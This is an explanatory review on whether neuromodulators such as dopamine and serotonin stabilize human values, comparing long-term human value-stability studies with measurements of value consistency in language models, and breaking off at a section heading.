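# Whether human neuromodulation stabilizes values in ways current AI systems lack

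## Values, neuromodulators and what drift means

Neuromodulators are chemicals that small groups of cells release widely in the brain, where they change how strongly other neurons respond and how fast the connections between neurons change. The best known are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. They take part in learning, attention and affect (emotion and mood). An emotion is a short response to a particular event, such as fright at a barking dog, while a mood is slower, reflects many recent events and has no single object. Many psychiatric medicines and drugs of abuse act on neuromodulators, which is one reason to suspect that these chemicals affect what people care about as well as how they feel.

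Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots have no neuromodulators, and most have nothing that does the same job while they are in use. Some researchers regard this as a serious gap. Whether it matters for values depends on whether neuromodulation keeps human values steady, adapts them to circumstances, or disturbs them.

### What can change when values seem to change

A value is a lasting priority that guides choices across situations, such as honesty or avoiding harm to others. A cashier who counts the change correctly only while the manager is watching has a prudent habit, but not the value of honesty.

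Suppose a nurse who has always put honesty ahead of sparing people's feelings tells a frightened patient a comforting half-truth during a night shift. Her priorities may have changed, so that she would now put kindness first in almost every situation. Or her priorities may be the same, but kindness weighed more than usual with this patient that night. Or neither the priorities nor their weight changed, and only her behavior did, because she misheard the question or was too tired to find better words. Her words would be the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires observing her repeatedly, in other situations and after the shift is over.

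An experiment with points instead of morals shows how much people's choices can change while their priority stays the same. Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, offered 27 people a series of rewards worth 5, 10 or 50 points, which they could take or let pass. Taking a reward used up time, which meant missing a later opportunity. In rich stretches, half the offers were worth 50 points, and in poor stretches, half were worth 5. The 10-point offer came up a third of the time in both, yet participants took it more often in poor stretches. They wanted points throughout, but the value they placed on a 10-point offer depended on what other offers were likely.

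Value drift is a change in an agent's values, or in the values its behavior shows, that nobody intended and that the agent did not reason its way to. Someone whose scruples fade over a year in a dishonest sales office has probably drifted, but someone who gives up meat after weighing the arguments has not. The definition includes behavior mainly to cover AI systems, which Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) hold in *NeuroAI and Beyond* have no genuine sense of values or of right and wrong. Even if they are right, we can still ask whether a system that refuses to help with fraud at the start of a week refuses at the end of it. But we often cannot tell from behavior alone whether a priority changed or only its weight.

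### How a neuromodulator differs from an ordinary signal

In ordinary signaling between neurons, one cell releases a transmitter at a synapse, a contact point where the receiving cell's receptors are tens of nanometers away. The signal arrives within about a millisecond and involves only those two cells. Neuromodulators mostly work by volume transmission, in which the molecules diffuse away from the release point and act on any cell within reach that has the right receptor (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*). The effects often last seconds or minutes, according to *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (2025), and sometimes longer.

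Few cells send these signals. In *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, Avery and Krichmar (2017) estimate that each pool has thousands of neurons in rodents and tens of thousands in humans, with fibers that reach broad areas of the brain. A source this small cannot send detailed instructions to each of its targets. It is better suited to signaling conditions that matter to many circuits at once, such as danger or an unexpected reward.

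Neuromodulators change gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to a given input. A neural population's output plotted against its input forms an S-shaped curve. *Structural Features of the Human Connectome* (2021) treats gain as the slope of this curve, which noradrenaline makes steeper. When the curve is steeper, a modest difference between two inputs produces a large difference between the responses. The connections between neurons don't change, so the effect can fade when the chemical clears. Gain is therefore a plausible mechanism for changing how much weight a priority has in one situation without changing the priority itself.

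Plasticity, the capacity of connections to change through learning, is another matter, because its results outlast the chemical. In the classic account of learning, a connection strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (2016) adds a further term:

rate of change of a connection = F(M, pre, post)

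Here "pre" and "post" stand for the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and M is a modulator signal that many connections share. In the simplest version, M multiplies the other terms, so the same joint activity changes a connection a good deal when M is large and very little when M is near zero. If a temporary brain state can alter a lasting priority, this is a likely mechanism.

The timing of neuromodulator release also matters. Dopamine neurons fire in the background at 0.2 to 10 impulses a second, and sometimes in faster bursts of 3 to 10 impulses. A burst can mark an event, such as an unexpected reward, while the background may set a more general condition. The two interact. Avery and Krichmar report that the noradrenaline system produces no bursts when its background activity is either too low or too high. Özçete and colleagues also warn against treating background dopamine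 as uniform. Its concentration falls steeply within a few milliseconds and a few micrometers of a release. Instruments that sample slowly blur these peaks into a constant level, and the phrase "high dopamine" hides the same variation.

Dopamine comes mainly from the midbrain and is closely tied to reward, movement and learning, though dopamine neurons also respond to merely new or striking things. Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, and researchers have linked it to patience, anxiety and the avoidance of harm. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine) comes from the locus coeruleus, also in the brainstem, and rises with arousal and surprise. Acetylcholine comes in large part from the basal forebrain and supports attention and learning from new sensory input. The four systems act on one another, so an experiment that targets one may disturb the others.

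### Reinforcement learning and Doya's proposal

Much of the theory about neuromodulators borrows from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

A woman expects lunch at a café to be worth 4, on her own scale, and it turns out to be worth 6. The reward she received minus the reward she expected, here +2, is the reward prediction error. She then revises her estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate, α. With α at 0.1 her estimate moves to 4.2, and with α at 0.5 it moves to 5. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives the rule of thumb that averaging over about N past experiences requires an α near 1/N. At 0.1 she is averaging over about ten lunches, and at 0.5 over about two. A high rate lets her notice quickly that the cook has left,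 but it also lets a single bad lunch sharply lower an estimate built on years of good ones.

Next she has to choose a café. Say her estimates are now 5 for the first and 4 for the second. A common formula makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to e^(β × estimate), where β, the "inverse temperature," controls how strictly her choices follow the estimates. She goes to the better café about 99 percent of the time at β = 5, 73 percent at β = 1, and 52 percent at β = 0.1. Some randomness is useful, since without it she would never learn that the second café had improved.

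Finally, rewards may lie ahead. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. A free meal worth 10 that is three visits away counts as about 7.3 now if γ is 0.9, and as 1.25 if γ is 0.5. With the future included, the prediction error becomes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(previous)

where r is the reward just received and V is the reward expected from a given situation onward. Textbooks call V a "value." "Estimated reward" is the safer name, because a person may estimate that a lie would pay handsomely and still hold honesty as a value.

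Engineers usually set α, β and γ by hand. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a small learning rate makes learning slow, a large one makes it oscillate, and a discount factor too close to 1 requires predictions that can't be made reliably in a changeable environment. A common remedy is to lower the learning rate gradually during training. This protects what the program learned early, but it fails if the environment later changes.

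No engineer tunes how an animal learns. In 2002, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that neuromodulators do this tuning, each broadcasting one quantity from the learning equations across the brain.

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | The estimate rises more after the outcome |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
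| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices follow the estimates more strictly |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New outcomes displace old estimates sooner |

The table leaves out the reward itself, r. Even if Doya were right in every row, his proposal would explain how fast someone learns, how far ahead she looks and how consistently she acts on her estimates, but not why being honest should feel rewarding to her. It bears on values indirectly. A short horizon can make her behavior depart from priorities she still has, and a long spell of fast learning under unusual conditions might teach her new ones.

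The proposal is a hypothesis, and its pairing of each chemical with a single quantity has not held up well. The claim about dopamine still has the most support, although *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) argues from experiments on mice that dopamine may set the speed of learning rather than carry the error signal.

The evidence on serotonin is mixed but leans toward Doya's account. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, pooled 107 placebo-controlled drug studies in healthy volunteers, 39 of them on serotonin. Raising serotonin made people discount delayed rewards less, by about a third of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from almost no effect to twice that size. It also improved learning from punishment, which Doya's table does not cover. In *Methylphenidate,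 but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats* (2024), citalopram, which acts on serotonin, did not make rats more patient. Priestley and colleagues found distinctive activity in the brain's main source of serotonin when people in their points task changed their policy toward an offer, but write that there is "little consensus" about what that source does.

The noradrenaline and acetylcholine rows have the weakest support. Two human experiments blocked noradrenaline with propranolol and got conflicting results. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues, 2022), 69 volunteers picked apples in a virtual orchard where each tree yielded less with every harvest. Those on propranolol relied less on the trees' value, as Doya's mapping would predict. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched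 by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021), participants on the drug chose less randomly. Different background levels of noradrenaline, or the difference between background firing and bursts, might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

The problem with assigning the learning rate to acetylcholine is that other neuromodulators also affect learning. In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* (2016), blocking acetylcholine slowed people's learning about a changing sequence, which fits the assignment, but blocking noradrenaline also altered what they learned about change. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed an experiment in which light pulses activated serotonin neurons while mice collected water. The pulses raised the learning rate, but only in choices that followed a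 long pause. Only four mice carried the light-sensitive neurons, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but later theorists have also assigned the learning rate to serotonin or noradrenaline. Doya's quantities are still useful for describing what a drug does to learning and choice, but his assignment of them to single chemicals is much less secure.

### How a language model gets its behavior

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer's software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. At this stage, the model can continue a sermon or a scam letter about equally well, because the text includes both.

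Post-training turns this general imitator into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to strengthen responses that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Most of what users would recognize as the model's values, such as its refusals and its candor about mistakes, forms at this stage. The quantities in Doya's table have counterparts in this process, but engineers control them. Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that learning rates typically follow a preset schedule and do not respond to the network's state. The developer or the user also sets the "temperature", the inverse of β, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

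Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its behavior can still change. Zador and colleagues describe the typical system as frozen from the end of training until a retrained successor replaces it. The context still varies. This is the text the model has available when it writes its next word, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In an earlier, smaller demonstration described by OIST, Wang and colleagues trained a network in 2018 on many versions of a game in which two options gave rewards with different probabilities. With its weights then held fixed, the network still adapted to new probabilities because its internal activity kept track of recent choices and rewards.

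### Where a model's values can drift

Values can drift within a context. Over a long conversation or task, the accumulated text may lead a model to do what it would have refused at the start. This drift normally ends with the conversation, because the next one starts with the same weights and an empty context. It can persist if the product saves notes from one session and adds them to another.

Drift through further training goes deeper because it changes the model's weights, and every later conversation starts from those altered weights. Fine-tuning, for instance, trains an existing model on a smaller set of data, perhaps to make it better at legal work. This can degrade what the model learned before, and it could also unintentionally make the model less truthful.

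A developer may also replace one model version with another. The new version may have been trained on different data and post-trained differently, so its values can differ even though neither model changed during use. Whether this counts as drift depends on what the developer intended. To users, it can seem that a familiar assistant's character has suddenly changed.

People have no such partitions. A person's brain keeps learning throughout life, and an evening's argument can affect her mood within minutes and her memory for years. She cannot go back to a saved copy. But she has some protection that a model lacks, because the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores single episodes quickly, while the outer cortex learns slowly across many of them, helped by replay during sleep. Zador and colleagues credit the interaction of fast and slow learning with making brains both adaptable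 and stable, and regard neuromodulators as a further control on that interaction. This complicates any comparison with AI, because if human values turn out to be steadier than a model's, layered memory could be the reason, with neuromodulators playing a minor part.

### Three candidate answers

Neuromodulation may stabilize values. Li and colleagues argue that artificial networks lack the long-term stability of brains largely because they lack this kind of regulation, and they say serotonin damps short-term fluctuations. Their position paper is mostly about the stability of learned skills, which a network may lose when it learns new ones. The same mechanisms may preserve both skills and values, but that claim needs its own evidence.

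Another view is that neuromodulation adapts values to circumstances. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), neuromodulators let one fixed circuit play several roles depending on context. On this view, the priorities stay in place while neuromodulators change how much each one counts at the moment, much as the 10-point offer counted for more in a poor stretch. An observer who saw only the choices could mistake this flexibility for drift.

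Neuromodulation may also unsettle values. Avery and Krichmar describe a model of the prefrontal cortex, a region that maintains goals, in which dopamine has opposite effects through two types of receptor. When the D1 type dominates, a pattern of activity persists until a strong input disrupts it. When the D2 type dominates, even weak inputs can push the network into another state. The model covers working memory over seconds, not character over years, but it gives a concrete reason why dopamine might protect a goal under some conditions and make it easier to disrupt under others.

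More than one of these answers could be true, for different chemicals or over different periods. A single choice made on a drug is weak evidence for any of them, since it may reflect a changed priority, a changed weight or a mistake. Testing whether the change appears in unrelated situations, and whether it lasts after the drug wears off, is much more informative.

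## How stable values are in people and in language models

Psychologists have tracked the values of the same people for up to 26 years, and researchers have begun to ask language models similar questions. Any theory about neuromodulation and values has to fit these findings. If human values hardly changed, for instance, it would be hard to argue that brain chemistry destabilizes them.

### Schwartz's ten values

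Most of this research relies on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He distinguished ten basic values by the goal behind each. Nine of them fall into four groups:

| Group | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not breaking social norms), tradition (respect for customs) |
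| Self-enhancement | Power (status and control over others), achievement (success through competence) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |

The tenth, hedonism, is the pursuit of pleasure and lies between the last two groups.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Someone who leaves a safe job to sail around the world, for example, gains stimulation but gives up security. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, note that people who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbors highly too. The ten values are broad, and honesty is not one of them. In a Dutch survey described below, "sincere and truthful" is one of five items that make up benevolence.

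Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) used a 20-item version in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*. One item begins, "Being very successful is important to him or her," and a high rating on it counts toward achievement. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers subtract each person's average rating from all of their scores to show how important each value is to them relative to the others.

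The measurement is rough because each value has so few items. In Gvirtz and colleagues' sample of 80,814 people, answers to the two security items, one about being organized and the other about stable government, were only weakly related. Their consistency was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Two kinds of stability

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another on a given value when they are measured again. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one person keeps the same order of priority among values. Researchers express both as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same both times, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

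Suppose three people rate three values at age 30 and again at 42. The scores are invented and aren't corrected for people who rate everything highly.

| | Benevolence | Security | Stimulation | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 → 5 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Bram | 5 → 6 | 4 → 5 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.0 |
| Chloe | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank-order stability | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

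Chloe used to rank stimulation above security and now ranks security first, so her ipsative stability is only 0.5. Anna and Bram have swapped places on benevolence, which lowers its rank-order stability, although it is still the top priority for both. Security has perfect rank-order stability even though all three rate it one point higher than before. Correlations don't detect a change that everyone shares, so the long-term studies also report average scores.

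### Values over decades

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated 36 guiding principles seven times, and the researchers combined these into nine of Schwartz's ten values. Over the twelve years, ipsative stability averaged 0.61 and rank-order stability 0.44. A quarter of participants had an ipsative stability of about 0.84 or more, another quarter had 0.47 or less, and one person's priorities almost completely reversed.

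Most of the gap between a rank-order stability of 0.44 and a perfect correlation had appeared within a year, since the average correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53. If people's values had kept changing at that rate, almost none of the original order would have remained by 2020. The early drop is therefore probably mostly measurement error, from vague items and careless answers, and real change was slow. Earlier studies cited in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) are consistent with this, with correlations averaging 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years.

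In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analyzed two German panels of people born between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. One panel consists of highly educated peace activists and sympathizers. The other represents the general population, though only about a fifth of its members provided data across the whole period. The table below shows correlations between each survey and the next, for single values in the Dutch study and for Schwartz's four groups of values in the German panels.

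| Panel | People | Period | Correlations between surveys | Gained importance | Lost importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German peace activists | 242 | 1999–2017 | 0.48 to 0.69 | Conservation, self-transcendence | Self-enhancement |
| German general population | 7,833 | 1990–2016 | 0.32 to 0.72 | Conservation, self-transcendence | Self-enhancement, openness to change |
| Dutch general population | 1,599 | 2008–2020 | 0.44 to 0.60 | Security, universalism, self-direction | Stimulation, power |

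The lowest German figure, 0.32, is for self-transcendence across a nine-year gap, from about age 26 to 35. Average changes were modest. Among the activists, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale in 18 years. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its earlier level, so a shorter study would have recorded a decline.

In the Dutch panel, values were less stable among younger people. Ipsative stability averaged 0.48 among people born after 1980 and 0.64 among those born between 1946 and 1964. However, the younger group had only 106 members, and the whole sample included only the quarter of original respondents who answered every survey. These respondents were older and slightly better educated than the rest, so values may be less stable in the general population. Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalyzed the same panel with 10,860 people aged 25 to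 70, including those who had missed surveys. They also found that people in mid-adulthood shift toward values focused on others and on society.

In the activist panel, over 40 percent of the variation in scores came from people answering differently at different times, but lasting upward or downward trends explained just 3 to 6 percent. The rest of the change over time was fluctuation or error. Even a lasting trend is not always value drift in the sense used here. A new father who comes to care more about security may have thought hard about it or never noticed the change, and his ratings would be the same either way.

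### The same dilemma twice

Moral choices can change within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants would not recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

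On average, people gave an answer different from their usual one 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the dilemma. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

Some of these reversals must be slips, and others may be changes of mind. To tell them apart, Keswani and colleagues looked for the rule behind each person's answers. From her 60 choices in a session, they estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They then used the weights from two different sessions to predict her choices between 10,000 new pairs of patients, and checked how often the two sets of predictions matched. Since some matches happen by chance, they calculated

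model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the Monday and Thursday predictions match for 80 percent of the pairs, and 50 percent would match by chance, her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures. Fifty-five people often changed their answers while their weights stayed much the same. The most likely explanation is noise, since their rule held but they applied it unevenly to difficult cases, like the nurse who was too tired to find better words. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably between sessions. That could be real change, but the weights are estimated from the answers, so careless answering would make them look unstable too.

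Participants with steady answers tended to focus increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have been working out what they really thought, or may have been tired and taking a shortcut, but concede that choices alone are not enough to tell which. Agreement between sessions fell slightly as the gap between them grew (a correlation of −0.12).

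### Language models and the topic of conversation

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, measured the two kinds of stability in 21 language models across changes of topic instead of over time. One copy of each model played a human user and opened a short conversation with another copy about grammar, chess or history, or asked it for a joke or a poem. The researchers then asked the second copy a question from a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They repeated this for every item and compared the model's priorities after different topics.

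The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84, followed by a compressed version of the same model at 0.82 and Qwen-72B at 0.73. Among the less stable models, Qwen-7B scored 0.18 and the base version of LLaMA-2-70b, which had only been pretrained, scored 0.17. Every model further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations was more stable than its base version, which fits the idea that a model's values form mostly in post-training.

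In another experiment, the models played either 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 real people. It tested whether the characters kept their places relative to one another, so that the most benevolent one after a talk about chess was still the most benevolent after a poem. Rank-order stability was much lower in this experiment. The highest scores were 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, both from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, while one version of GPT-3.5 scored only 0.15 with the fictional characters.

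Kovač and colleagues compared the models with people in two earlier studies, one of children from age 10 to 12 and the other of young adults from 20 to 28. Rank-order stability was 0.57 in the children and 0.66 in the adults, higher than in any of the models. Ipsative stability was 0.66 in the children and 0.59 in the adults, which four of the models matched or exceeded. The researchers note that the comparison favors the models, because the people had lived through two or eight years while the models had only changed conversation topics. They conclude that a model below the human figure is less stable than people, but a model above it may not be more stable.

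A fairer test would be to question people twice on the same day, before and after an unrelated chat. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes close to this, and found that interacting with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities toward values with a personal focus, such as achievement and stimulation, and away from social ones. A conversation can therefore change people's answers too, although the size of the effect can't be compared directly with the figures for models.

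Playing a character also differs from having values. When Kovač and colleagues lengthened the conversations from 3 messages to 43, the rank-order stability of Mixtral's fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its ipsative stability stayed high. The characters were becoming more alike, which is a failure of role-playing but may also mean that the model was returning to its own stable value profile.

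Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire. When given plain instructions, the models did not show the human pattern, in which neighboring values tend to be held together. When told to answer as a person who cares about one particular thing, such as obeying all rules and laws, they produced a pattern that closely resembled the human one. A model can evidently reproduce a coherent set of human values on request, so coherent answers given in an assigned role are weak evidence of what the model prioritizes without one.

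### Newer models

The models in those two studies are now old. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) is a closer match to the kidney experiment. Lee made eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of Schwartz's values in professional dilemmas. When Lee repeated the prompts later, 1.4 to 8.3 percent of the choices changed. High agreement is unsurprising because Lee had set the temperature to 0, which leaves little randomness.

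Retelling the dilemma mattered more. Each model wrote five versions of a dilemma with the same profession, stakes, deadline and conflicting values, and chose the same value in all five in only 57 to 69 percent of cases. Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices always agreed, but this is guaranteed with two options and five answers. A more useful measure is how often a model departed from its usual choice. When the five choices are not unanimous, one or two are in the minority, so between 6 and 17 percent of all choices were departures, close to the 6 to 20 percent in people.

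The resemblance is suggestive at best. The kidney dilemmas were the same each time except for their order, while the models invented new stories, and a new story may contain a good reason to choose differently. Lee's study is also a single-author working paper with some inconsistencies. For example, Lee gives the interval before the repeated test as three to four weeks, which is impossible for two models first tested on April 9 and 10 because data collection ended on April 10.

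Some of the changes in Lee's results look more like adaptation than inconsistency, and people might well make them too. DeepSeek V3.2 chose universalism most often overall, but chose security most often in dilemmas about defense. All eight models also gave security more weight when the deadline was immediate.

A change in values is harder to defend when it depends on what kind of text the model is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models while the models worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The models' priorities stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that valued 10 lives in one region the same as 10 in another might value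 them the same as about 25 when given a different writing task. In a related test that ranked countries on traits such as coolness and democracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant shifts in 33 of 60 comparisons. The small Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive, with 15. More capable models were not more consistent here, perhaps because they pick up more of what a task implies.

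Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about stability in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and found that the answers varied around a stable center. For 11 of 21 representative models, the spread was smaller than in any national population in their survey data. But the spread within a nation comes from differences between people, so showing that a model is steadier than a person would require comparing it with one person's repeated answers. Spread also differed widely between models, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.08 on the study's measure and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.48.

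Models differ even more when a prompt pushes against a value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports how strongly models expressed each of the ten values under favorable, neutral and opposing prompts. When those scores are ranked, the ipsative stability between neutral and opposing prompts is about 0.99 for GPT-5.6, 0.76 for Claude-4.5 and 0.13 for Gemini-3. In Gemini-3, universalism dropped from second place to ninth. The order of values a user observes therefore depends heavily on the prompt in Gemini-3, but hardly at all in GPT-5.6. A model that changes its answers under an opposing prompt may simply be doing what the user asked, which is often what the user wants.

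### Simulated societies

Studying changes that build up over many conversations requires a different kind of experiment. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 simulated people, each based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. They placed each one on two scales, from traditional to secular and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The simulated people then debated topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Each had about six conversations on average and carried a written summary from one to the next. Another language model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values they expressed.

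Only a few characters changed position. Under the strict criterion, which counts a move from a clear position to a balanced one as a change, 1.9 percent changed when played by GPT-4o, 3.9 percent by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.4 percent by the small Gemma-4-E4B. When the researchers counted a balanced position as compatible with the original one, the figures fell to 0.8, 1.0 and 2.4 percent.

These numbers probably understate how much the characters' values changed. Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two conversations, and this overlap makes later changes look smaller. But some of the changes may have been deliberate rather than drift, because the characters recorded after each debate whether they meant to revise their values.

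A larger problem than drift was that fewer than half of the characters clearly expressed their assigned values even in their first two conversations (44 percent with GPT-4o and 32 percent with Gemma-4-E4B). A low rate of drift is much less reassuring if the values were wrong from the start. Many characters ended up traditional and focused on survival, whatever their starting point. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, 10 percent of characters were assigned to that category, but 37 percent ended up in it. Removing age, nationality and other personal details raised GPT-4o's success rate to 71 percent in a smaller test, so those details seem to have interfered with the assigned values. These results don't establish how stable the models' own values are. A later section covers drift in an assistant that is not playing a character.

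### Answers and actions

Questionnaires are useful only if the answers relate to behavior, and in language models the connection is weak. *STONIC* (2026) measured the values of open models in several ways, and conformity ranked ninth out of ten with one method and first with another. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews that work, reports a median rank correlation of 0.04 between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations, based on 14 models. For these models, the questionnaire answers predict almost nothing about which values their writing expresses.

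Kovač and colleagues found a somewhat closer link between values and behavior when their fictional characters met a beggar and could give away up to ten coins. With the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more and those who scored higher on power gave less, but the correlation between benevolence and giving stayed below 0.3.

People have the same problem, though perhaps to a different degree. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten leading models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values they endorsed matched their choices in concrete scenarios only to a limited extent. The long panel studies recorded how people rated their values, not how they behaved, so someone who rated sincerity highly for twelve years may still have told more lies in the last year than in the first.

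## Dopamine and learning what to want

People are born wanting food, warmth and company. They learn to want many other things, such as a promotion or a tidy kitchen, and dopamine is central to the best-tested account of this learning. People might also keep their old wants by repeatedly relearning them through the same process. If something interfered with that process, it might replace the old wants instead.

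### How a light comes to be worth something

In the café example, one surprising lunch changed an expectation. Most rewards have a lead-up, though, such as the smell of cooking from the street. In temporal-difference learning, the method behind the formula in the first section, the learner revises its expectations at every moment of the lead-up:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The symbols are the same as in the first section, and t and t+1 are successive moments. The prediction error δ(t) can be large even when r(t) is zero, because an increase in expected future reward raises it as much as an immediate reward does.

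Suppose a light comes on at moments a monkey can't predict, and a drop of juice worth 10 normally follows. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the learning rate α is 0.5. When the light comes on, the error equals the value the monkey now expects, since it expected nothing a moment earlier. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 minus that expected value, and the expected value for the light changes by half the error. On the fifth trial below, the juice doesn't come.

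| Trial | Estimate for the light | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | +5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | +8.75 | +1.25 | 9.4 |
| 5 (no juice) | 9.4 | +9.4 | −9.4 | 4.7 |

Over the first four trials, the error moves from the juice to the light. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this method with recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys and showed that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way. A monkey saw a small light, touched a lever and received juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its background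 rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The prediction error then has to change connections between neurons. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, dopamine fibers end on the same spines that receive input from the cortex, so dopamine can act on the connections that were active when the error occurred. In Schultz and colleagues' model, each connection changes by α × its own activity × δ. This is the three-factor rule from the first section, with the prediction error δ as the modulator M.

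After training, the light itself works as a reward, although it is of no use to the monkey. This process can also repeat. When two lights appear in sequence, the model predicts that the response will move to the earlier one. A person might learn to want money in this way, and later to want the qualification that leads to a well-paid job.

This kind of learning depends on surprise. If a light already predicts food and experimenters then add a sound, rats learn nothing about the sound, because the food produces no error. The error signal also doesn't identify the reward. The monkeys' neurons responded alike to apple and juice, though they did not fire the same bursts for a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other circuits must keep track of what the reward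 was, and bodily need, discussed in a later section, affects how much it is worth.

The same account fits human choices. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues, 2006), some participants took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which reduces dopamine's effects. Those on levodopa were more likely to choose the most rewarding option. A standard learning model reproduced both groups' choices once it included the size of their prediction errors. Levodopa can also affect choices about harming other people, as the next section discusses.

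### Teaching or motivating?

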